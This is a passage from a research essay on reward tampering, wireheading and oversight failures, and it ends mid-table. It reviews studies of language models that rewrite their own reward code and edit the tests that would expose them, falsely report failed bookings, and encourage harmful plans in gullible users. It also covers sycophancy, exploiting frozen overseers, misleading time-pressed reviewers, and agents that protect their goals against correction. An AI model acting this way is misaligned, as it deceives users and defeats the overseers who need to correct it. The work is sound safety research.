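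The reinforcement learner needs the box to replace only its reward number, so it can still observe the world and reason about it. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker need it to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world as it is. Ring and Orseau also argue that if the environment can rewrite the agents' code, the reinforcement learner will behave like an agent that aims only to survive. This is a reason to doubt that a wireheading system would be harmless.

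They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. This is hard to accept, because a knowledge-seeker would write a report or clean a room only if doing so taught it something. Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for many kinds of agent.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Hibbard's alternative starts from how people think about being wired to an electrode. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* explains that people refuse because of what they care about now, such as their health and relationships. They might give life with the electrode the highest rating once they were wired up, but they have to decide before then.

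Everitt and colleagues turn this into a design rule, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary reinforcement learner and an agent that follows the rule add up different things:

ordinary agent: each future state, scored by the reward function in force *at that time*

present-function agent: each future state, scored by the reward function in force *now*

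If the present-function agent considers rewriting its reward function to give the maximum reward for every outcome, it evaluates the resulting future with its current function. That future scores badly because it contains no finished work.

They illustrate the rule with a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the numbers initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds by mistake. A user corrects the numbers if the robot passes by. The robot can also flip either number by standing on a certain tile.

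- An ordinary agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- A present-function agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour stays away from both the tiles and the user. It goes on collecting rocks.
- A present-function agent that plans as if its function would never change has no reason to seek out or avoid either. It lets the user correct it, and then it collects diamonds.

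A robot that protects its function is safe from wireheading, but it also resists its designers. Designers who want to correct a robot's mistakes therefore need one that ignores future changes to its function, and they give up some protection against accidental changes.

One assumption behind the guarantees is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. For the agent that plans around future changes, the function must also carry no useful information. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacted.

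Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal. This agent would go straight to the user to learn what to collect. But it might also interrogate the user by force, and its conclusions depend on what the designers told it about how corrections relate to the goal.

Scoring plans with today's reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. In another version of the example, the robot can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Today's function gives a high score to any image full of diamonds, including a fake one that the robot plans to see tomorrow. Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image, and Everitt and colleagues adopt this proposal. Taping pictures to the lens then doesn't raise the score, because the robot knows that the diamonds aren't real.

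This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly, and a capable agent might find beliefs that the function misreads. It also requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world. Hibbard replies that an agent without one will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

The rule also can't repair a bad goal, since a robot that protects a mistaken function still does exactly what that function rewards. And it applies only to agents that make plans and score them, whereas the report-writer's training program doesn't consult any plan. If the system writes to the ratings file during training, the program strengthens that behaviour, whichever function the system would have used to judge it. A system could therefore learn to tamper without wanting reward, and whether training produces systems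 that do want it is a separate question.

### Tampering by language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns mild gaming goes on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattering a user's political views and finally by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model a task it hadn't trained on, with access to the code that computed its reward.

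The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The difference is too large to be chance, so learning to game made tampering more likely. But the model tampered in only about one in 700 trials, in a setting the experimenters had built to make it easy.

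Africa and Ting went straight to the last step by letting models set their own reward. Their proof that tampering beats honest work assumes that the agent can keep tampering. Suppose instead that tampering earns a reward of 1 once, after which the overseer shuts the system down, while honest work earns r at every step. If the agent discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step, honest work is worth r/(1 − γ). With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is 50, far more than the 1 from tampering. An overseer who reliably catches tampering can therefore make honest work the better choice.

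In the condition where the model's own grade was the reward, the proof implies that the model will give itself the top grade, 1. It implies nothing about the quality of the answer, because a good answer graded 1 receives the same reward as a bad one. The results for the different tasks fit this. Grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, far less than in summarisation. Mistral-7B still got about 75 per cent of single-digit sums right while inflating its grades.

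The model may have kept doing easy sums because it already could and nothing in the reward pushed it to stop. This is a simpler explanation than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward, which can't be right for this condition because the task earned no reward. If the simpler explanation is right, wireheading removes the pressure that kept a system's work good but doesn't make the system abandon that work. How much quality survives depends on what the system could do beforehand.

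### A capped reward and a cheap reset

If tampering can yield only a limited reward, and doing the task yields more, a good optimiser should do the task. In the single-author preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with small simulated agents. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1 and shrank slightly with each step taken.

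The agent also had three needs, modelled loosely on hunger: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew a little at every step, and fell when the agent met it. The sum of their squares was the agent's *drive*, D, which started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At every step the agent gained reward equal to any fall in D, or lost reward equal to any rise.

Metoyer then let some of the agents reset all three needs to zero with an action that otherwise did nothing. This is input tampering, because the action changes the needs, which are the reward function's inputs, but not the function itself. The agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they learned in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

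The reset looks like a source of endless reward, but it isn't. The rewards for relief over T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₋ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

where D₋ is the drive just before the last step. Every term in the middle cancels. The drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, 0.75. For example, the first press pays 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after 16 steps each stands at 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. A second press pays 0.03, but the agent has just lost 0.03 while its needs grew. Discounting later rewards doesn't raise the limit.

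An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75, however it uses the reset. Metoyer compared this with the best routes to the goal on 200 random layouts. At the settings used in training, an agent that pressed once or twice and also reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned about 0.7. (Metoyer did this comparison after the experiments, but it is a calculation and doesn't depend on what the agents did.)

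So the agents would have earned more total reward by doing the task, but the learning algorithm did not find that behaviour. They settled at less than half of the available reward, which is a problem for premise 4, that an optimiser settles where the signal is highest. On every layout that Metoyer checked, earning the highest reward required reaching the goal, so better optimisation would have served the designers too.

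The agents' choices stayed close to random, so it would also be misleading to say that they became addicted to the reset. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press 14 per cent of the time, and in two of the four settings the trained agents pressed less often than that. In Metoyer's summary, the algorithm failed to learn the task and adjusted its pressing to how fast the needs grew.

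Part of the reason may be that a reset removes rewards that would have guided the agent. When the need to pick things up is at 0.5, taking the key gives a reward of about 0.25, but just after a reset it gives almost none. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs, which were rewarded only for reaching the goal, learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while comparable agents that had needs and could reset them learned it in 1 of 20.

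Gaming also appeared in some runs without the reset. When the needs grew fastest, nine of ten agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, although this left them with a negative total because their other needs went unmet.

Metoyer then charged the agents for each press.

| Price per press | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
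| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 for pressing, a tenth of the maximum reward for reaching the goal, was enough to get the agents doing the task again in every run. In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, the ideal agent presses once and then goes to the goal, but most of the real agents kept pressing and never learned to reach it. A designer who set the penalty by calculating what an ideal agent would do could therefore set it too low.

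The experiments used small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses Metoyer stated in advance failed. The remedy also depended on knowing exactly which action to penalise, and a company whose report-writer has found its own way into the ratings file can't penalise that until somebody notices.

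## When the optimiser outmatches its overseer: the comparison with adversarial training

Premise 3 can come true without any tampering if the report-writer outmatches its reviewer. When the overseer is a machine, the obvious response is to keep training it. Researchers who build image generators have done this since 2014 and have learned a good deal about what happens when either side gets ahead.

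### Generator and discriminator

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. The *generator* turns random numbers into pictures or other data. The *discriminator* takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from a collection of real examples rather than from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Here the generator is the optimiser, the discriminator is its overseer, and the intended objective is to produce pictures like the real ones.

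Both networks train on a single quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated pictures

D(x) is the probability that the discriminator gives to picture x. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If real pictures occur at x with density p_real and generated ones with density p_gen, the best discriminator for a fixed generator is

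D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

The proof is that the picture x contributes p_real × log D + p_gen × log(1 − D) to V, and that expression is highest when D equals the ratio above.

When the two densities are equal everywhere, the best discriminator answers "one half" to every picture, and V is 2 × log ½, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value any generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that only a perfect copy of the real distribution reaches it. They also proved that training produces this copy if the discriminator reaches its best after every step and the generator's distribution changes a little at a time. The second proof assumes that training can reshape the generator's distribution freely. A real generator is a network, in which changing one weight alters many pictures at once, so the proof doesn't apply to it. *NIPS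 2016 Tutorial* (2017) therefore describes this version of the game as mostly of theoretical interest.

In practice, developers alternate between updating the discriminator and the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator "must not be trained too much without updating D", the discriminator. If the discriminator is frozen, the best generator ignores its random numbers and always produces the picture the discriminator rates most real. Researchers call the milder form of this *mode collapse*. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as a generator exploiting the discriminator's weaknesses and learning only the few types of sample that fool it.

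### A worked example

Suppose that each picture is a single number. The real data follow a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator's outputs have the same spread but centre on −3, and training can move only that centre. The formula for the best discriminator becomes simple when we write it as log-odds, which are the logarithm of p_real/p_gen:

log-odds that x is real = (x + 3)²/2 − x²/2 = 3x + 4.5

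An output of −3 gets log-odds of −4.5, or odds of about 90 to 1 against its being real. The average of the real data, 0, gets +4.5. As in the pigeons' peak shift, the score keeps rising past that average. An output of 3 gets +13.5 and an output of 10 gets +34.5, although only about one in 740 real samples is as high as 3.

If the developer now freezes this discriminator and the generator moves its centre in whichever direction raises the average log-odds, the centre moves from −3 through 0 and never stops, because the slope is 3 everywhere. The score keeps rising, but the resemblance to real data improves only until the centre reaches 0 and then gets worse, as in the measured curves of over-optimisation. If the developer retrains the discriminator when the centre has reached +3, its log-odds become −3x + 4.5, which pushes the generator back towards the real data.

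The example also lets us calculate exactly how often the developer must retrain the discriminator. When the generator's centre is at m, the best discriminator has slope −m. If each training step moves the centre by a tenth of the slope, then k steps against a frozen discriminator move it from m to m × (1 − k/10).

| Generator steps between retrainings | Centre of the output at successive retrainings | Result |
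|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, −2.7, −2.43, −2.19, … | Settles at 0 |
| 15 | −3, +1.5, −0.75, +0.38, … | Overshoots, then settles at 0 |
| 20 | −3, +3, −3, +3, … | Swings for ever |
| 25 | −3, +4.5, −6.75, +10.1, … | Gets steadily worse |

With 25 steps between retrainings, the output drifts further from the real data every time, even though the developer keeps replacing the discriminator with the best possible one. Each new discriminator is accurate for the generator as it was at retraining, but not for what the generator becomes over the next 25 steps. If the generator took steps twice as large, the discriminator would need retraining twice as often. So in this setting an optimiser outmatches its overseer by changing faster, and a developer can restore the balance by retraining the overseer more often or slowing the optimiser.

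### An overseer that is too good

Training a GAN also fails when the discriminator, as overseer, is far better than the generator it oversees. The original rule has the generator lower log(1 − D), which makes the push on an output at x equal to the slope multiplied by D(x). In the example, D is about 0.011 for an output at −3, so the push is 0.03 instead of 3. If the generator started at −6, an output there would get a push of about 0.0000001. The worse the generator is, the less it learns from a discriminator that can reliably tell its outputs from real data. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this problem and recommended that the generator raise log D instead, which gives a strong push at the start.

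Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained why the problem is worse for pictures than for numbers on a line. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible arrangements of pixels, and so do a generator's outputs. Like two curves drawn at random on paper, two such sheets may cross but will almost never run along each other. A discriminator can therefore be perfect, giving 1 to practically every real picture and 0 to practically every generated one. Its score stays constant under small changes to almost any picture, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that as a discriminator approaches this perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original rule shrinks to zero.

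They also measured this by training a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100 per cent accuracy in under 50 steps, even when the pictures were very good. After 4,000 steps the gradient had fallen by as much as five orders of magnitude. Under the alternative rule, the gradient grew and became so noisy that the updates made the pictures worse.

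A report-writer whose reviewer gives every report a 0 is in a similar position. Training strengthens whatever scored higher than the rest, and nothing did. But this failure comes from a judge that only answers "real" or "fake", and a strong judge can give more information. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding noise to both the real and the generated pictures, which thickens the two sheets until they overlap. The generator must train on the noisy pictures too, they warn, because otherwise it can find adversarial examples that the discriminator's training doesn't protect against. They also discuss the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. In the example this distance is 3, and it falls smoothly as the generator improves. Similarly, an overseer that can measure how far a report falls short remains useful even when it is much better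 than the writer.

### Frozen and refreshed reward models

A reward model that developers train once and then leave alone is like the frozen discriminator. Updating it takes more work than updating a GAN's discriminator, because somebody has to judge the new outputs. Developers can retrain the discriminator on new outputs from the generator without this step, since they already know which pictures are real.

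*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* contains an early test of the difference. The system either collected comparisons between pairs of clips throughout training or collected them all at the start. Reward models trained only on the early comparisons did badly. In the video game Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The comparisons came from the game's real score, not from people, so poor judgement can't explain the result. The reward model had learned from the play of an untrained agent, which probably loses many more points than it wins, so it captured only part of what the score rewards. The paper concludes that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

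Recent work trains the overseer and the policy together. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, by Wu, Brade and colleagues, studies a system that plays chords to a live melody without knowing what comes next. When they rewarded it for harmony alone, it repeated a few safe chords. Adding a discriminator that compares the system's playing with human accompaniment restored the variety of chords to nearly the human level while keeping the harmony good. In a blind test, 12 expert musicians found that the new version adapted faster and gave them more control. After a warm-up, the method updates the discriminator only when the policy's average score against it passes a threshold, so that the overseer doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

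In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of overseer to train language models to write biographies and computer programs. A second language model, the *critic*, reads each output and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input that would crash a program. An external validator then checks whether the error is real, which for biographies means comparing the claim with Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 if it has found a real error, otherwise the writer earns 1, and the other model gets 0.

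To find out which parts mattered, they froze the critic in one variant and replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in another. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
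| Critic trained with the writer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The paper treats the frozen critic's slightly higher share as superficial, because the writer got it by stating fewer facts. That is reasonable if the aim is an informative biography. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding false statements would prefer the frozen critic, whose writer made about one fewer error per biography. Which critic is better depends on what the developers wanted, so the experiment can't settle it.

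In programming, the frozen critic fell clearly behind the one that kept training. The share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug dropped from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39 per cent. This gap doesn't seem to come from the frozen critic having fewer bugs to find, because the writer facing the adapting critic improved more. The effect on the programs was small. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the writer solved 92.1 per cent with the frozen critic and 93.3 per cent with the adapting one, a difference of two problems.

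The random verdicts give the most useful result for premise 3. The two models still competed, but the writer ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The improvement in accuracy came from the checks against Wikipedia, and the contest only helped direct those checks to where they were needed. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, the method needed about 77,000 checks, against 439,000 for a method that verified every fact, and gave slightly better accuracy. But a developer who has no reliable check gains nothing from making two models compete.

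### The most face-like picture

The success of image generators has led people to opposite conclusions about whether AI systems can learn what humans want. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace responded to the argument that human values are so complicated that any learned version will miss something vital. She pointed out that faces are complicated too, and that a face without a nose would be badly wrong. Yet image generators produce faces with noses, and they seem to leave out nothing important.

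Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, replied that we should look at the picture such a network scores as most face-like, which doesn't look human. Critics answered that nobody generates faces that way. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, learn to remove noise that developers add to pictures, and make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. They produce faces that look fine without searching for a maximum of anything.

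Much of this disagreement comes from using "most face-like" for three different pictures.

| Meaning of "most face-like" | How to produce it | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical of what a face generator makes | Set the generator's random numbers to their average | An ordinary face |
| Highest score from a face classifier | Search all possible pictures | Usually not a human face |
| High score from a classifier, among pictures that a generator is likely to make | Steer the generator towards higher scores | A clear face, unless the steering is too strong |

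Grace's evidence concerns typical outputs. Her example was a website that shows a new artificial face on each visit. The faces came from a GAN, and they are good partly because developers kept training the discriminator alongside the generator. The GAN makes faces reliably, but that is no evidence that its discriminator could withstand a search for the highest-scoring image. Soares's point is about such a search, and activation maximisation supports it, since the images that activate a network most strongly rarely look like photographs.

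A model's typical output can differ from its most probable one. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found that a translation model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences they tested. The model still translated well because the usual way of generating text never found the empty translation.

A language model that only imitates text resembles the face generator, while one trained by RLHF resembles the steered generator. The mathematics is nearly the same. Ideal steering multiplies each picture's ordinary probability by e^(strength × score) and rescales. The same formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with 1/β as the strength, so stronger steering corresponds to a weaker penalty. Only an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest rating, with nothing to keep it near familiar ones, resembles the search for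 the picture the classifier scores highest.

The critics are therefore right about image generators, and about imitation in general. But developers use reinforcement learning to get better outputs than the typical ones, and they do this by steering harder. Steering works well for faces because ordinary pictures contain plenty of good faces, so the generator has to change little. If a generator had learned only from pictures without people, a face classifier would probably steer it towards something strange. A company that wants its report-writer to do better research than any person has done is closer to that case.

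Pictures of faces are also unusually easy to oversee, because anyone can tell at a glance whether a face looks normal, and a bad picture does no harm. An overseer judging a plan has to predict its consequences. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent for pictures but may be unacceptable for plans that nobody can undo.

### Does joint training produce a good overseer?

When a GAN reaches equilibrium, the generator is perfect, so the discriminator is useless. In the worked example, once the generator's centre is at 0, the log-odds are 0 for every x, so the discriminator gives a probability of one half both to a real number near 0 and to a million. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the theory doesn't define the best discriminator for pictures that neither the data nor the generator ever produces. A developer who used a successful GAN's discriminator to judge a new, stronger optimiser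 would have no reason to trust it.

This matters because joint training has two possible aims. A developer may want only a good policy, in which case the overseer can have many flaws as long as it corrects each one before the policy exploits it much. Or the developer may want an overseer that will still work after training has ended or a more capable system has replaced the policy. The evidence on the second aim is discouraging, and the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go.

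Strong Go programs learn by playing against themselves, so each one always faces an opponent of its own strength. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the program trains on the real objective rather than a proxy. Go is therefore a good test of whether joint training can produce a player without serious weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and trained an opponent whose only reward was for beating it. The opponent eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even with KataGo set to play far above human level. Its main trick is to let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the opponent's stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The same trick worked against other programs, and a strong amateur,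 Kellin Pelrine, learned to win with it without a computer's help.

The trained opponent beat KataGo almost every time, but it played bad Go and lost to human amateurs. Beating KataGo ought to be an excellent proxy for playing well, since nobody had managed it before without playing well. So an optimiser doesn't need to be more capable than its overseer in general. It needs to find only one weakness, which it can do by training against a frozen copy for as long as it takes. If the overseer is frozen, the "capable enough optimiser" in premise 3 can be quite weak.

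Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained a new attacker against each repaired program.

| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions that contain the trick | 91% |
| Nine rounds that alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it | 81% |
| A different network design, trained from scratch | 78% |

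The repaired programs resisted the attacks they had trained on. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. A person who understands why the ring is in danger will recognise it in any shape or position on the board, but after nine rounds KataGo had learned to resist only particular versions. For this program, at least, training against an adversary made the overseer harder to fool but did not give it the general understanding the developers wanted.

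These experiments are harsher than most training. The attackers could play unlimited games against an opponent that couldn't change, and no penalty kept them near normal play. An overseer that keeps training can respond to a new trick while the policy is still discovering it. In the Go experiments with alternating rounds, the last attacker succeeded because the program stopped learning first. A developer who keeps updating the overseer may never face that situation.

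But continual refreshing works only if mistakes remain correctable. In the worked example, the generator could go from −3 to +3 and come back, because a bad number does no harm and can't prevent the next retraining. The same correction isn't available when a policy does irreversible damage between two retrainings or influences the data used to retrain its overseer. Refreshing also requires new verdicts that are better than the overseer's own. Wikipedia supplied these for biographies. For work that people can't check, the developer has to get them from somewhere else, and human raters have weaknesses of their own.

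For machine overseers, then, premise 3 is well supported if the overseer is frozen and the optimiser can keep training against it. It is much less certain if developers keep updating the overseer with reliable verdicts. In that case, the outcome depends on whether the overseer or the optimiser changes faster.

### Agents that don't look for the highest grade

All of these remedies try to build a better grader. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that developers should instead avoid designs in which an agent searches for whatever plan a grader will rate highest. Such an agent has an incentive to find the grader's errors, because an error in its favour counts as much as a real achievement. As the agent becomes more capable, it can examine more plans, and the grader has to judge every one of them correctly.

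Turner contrasts two children whose mothers want them to work hard. One cares about hard work, while the other cares about making plans that his idea of his mother would rate highly for hard work. If the second child discovers an odd plan that would confuse her into giving it an enormous rating, he will choose it. The first child has no use for that plan, because confusing his mother, or himself, doesn't get any work done. He also doesn't need a perfect definition of hard work, since a rough idea is enough to get him to open a book and he isn't searching for the strangest thing that would satisfy it.

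One objection is that the hard-working child also has to compare plans. If he considered billions of them and chose whichever seemed to involve the most work, he would run into the optimiser's curse too. Turner answers that a sensible agent instead thinks of a few plans that its values suggest. Because it wants the result and not the rating, it can also avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it.

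This is a good answer to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. It is less convincing for the other forms, which, as the heroin example showed, don't require anyone to exploit the measure on purpose. An agent of the kind Turner recommends is safer to the extent that it searches less or can detect when its own judgement is unreliable. Searching less is a constraint on optimisation, with the same drawback as a quantiliser's.

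The proposal also leaves open how to build such an agent. Developers mostly train systems with rewards from a grader. If that grader overrates padded reports, a system that cares about good work may learn to treat padding as good work.

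## When the overseer is a person

A developer can retrain a discriminator after every training step. Human reviewers also learn, but over weeks or years, and a company can't issue a corrected version of their judgement when a system finds a flaw in it. Reviewers are also short of time, so they rate a lot of work they haven't properly checked.

Suppose that a reviewer can check only a fraction q of the answers she receives. She approves a checked answer if it is correct and an unchecked one if it looks convincing. If c is the share of answers that are correct, p is the share that look convincing, and neither depends on which answers she can check, then

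approval rate = q × c + (1 − q) × p

If the reviewer can check only one answer in five (q = 0.2), ten more correct answers in every hundred raise her approval rate by 2 points, while ten more convincing ones raise it by 8. Training could then raise the share of convincing answers (p) from 60 to 90 per cent while the share of correct answers (c) falls from 70 to 60 per cent, and her approval rate would rise from 62 to 84 per cent. If she could check four answers in five, the same change would lower her approval rate from 68 to 66 per cent.

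### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in real reviewers. They trained two kinds of language model, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. Reviewers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and 10 minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts.

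RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the reviewers' verdicts a good deal.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
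| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reviewers in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Their error rate also rose by more than their approval rate did. Since the share of correct answers didn't change, they must also have rejected more of the correct ones.

The reward for programs was based on how reviewers check code. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any code that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The resulting code was harder to read, which made reviewers rely more on testing, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all of the reviewers' tests, although it passed just 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests and the program from before RLHF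 passed 58.3 per cent.

Other researchers have cited this study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and found serious problems with the question-answering half. The training program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. In terms of the formula, q was zero and the model had almost no way to raise c, so training could improve little except p. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the model picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

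They then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. With the newer model and the stories still cut short, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers.

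A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that many companies cut long texts during training, and that real reviewers don't have time to check long articles either. The second point is fair, because the case at issue is a reviewer who can't read the source. But it doesn't justify hiding the source from the system, which then can't be right even if training rewards it for being right.

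The programming result holds up better. The training program cut short about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The result rests on only ten reviewers, all students. Still, the trained model resembles the opponent that beat KataGo. It was hardly better at programming than before training, and it beat its reviewers only by passing the checks they could do in ten minutes.

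*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI assistants. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of answers the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. In one of its benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Training on users' approval

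Paid raters at least have instructions to look for errors. Companies can also train on the reactions of ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the system tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The system learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, and the system learned to encourage them.

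Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The system learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The reward favours this because a system that treated all users the same way would lose the approval of either the 2 per cent or the other 98 per cent.

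Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If behaviour changes in only one conversation out of fifty, average scores hardly change. The system that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

The experimenters instructed the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so the results can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to target, because a system usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can only use tricks that work on raters in general.

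A few months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

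The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the primary signal was a constraint in the sense of premise 2, and the developers loosened it unintentionally. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes.

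OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial. The trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in it.

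OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the old version the next day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode supports premise 3 for users' ratings. But the company noticed the problem within days and could undo the change, so the larger system of oversight, which included people reading what the model wrote, eventually worked.

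### Persuasion against experts

Flattery works only on people who want it, so to outmatch a careful reviewer, a system would have to change her mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The experimenters didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

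| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
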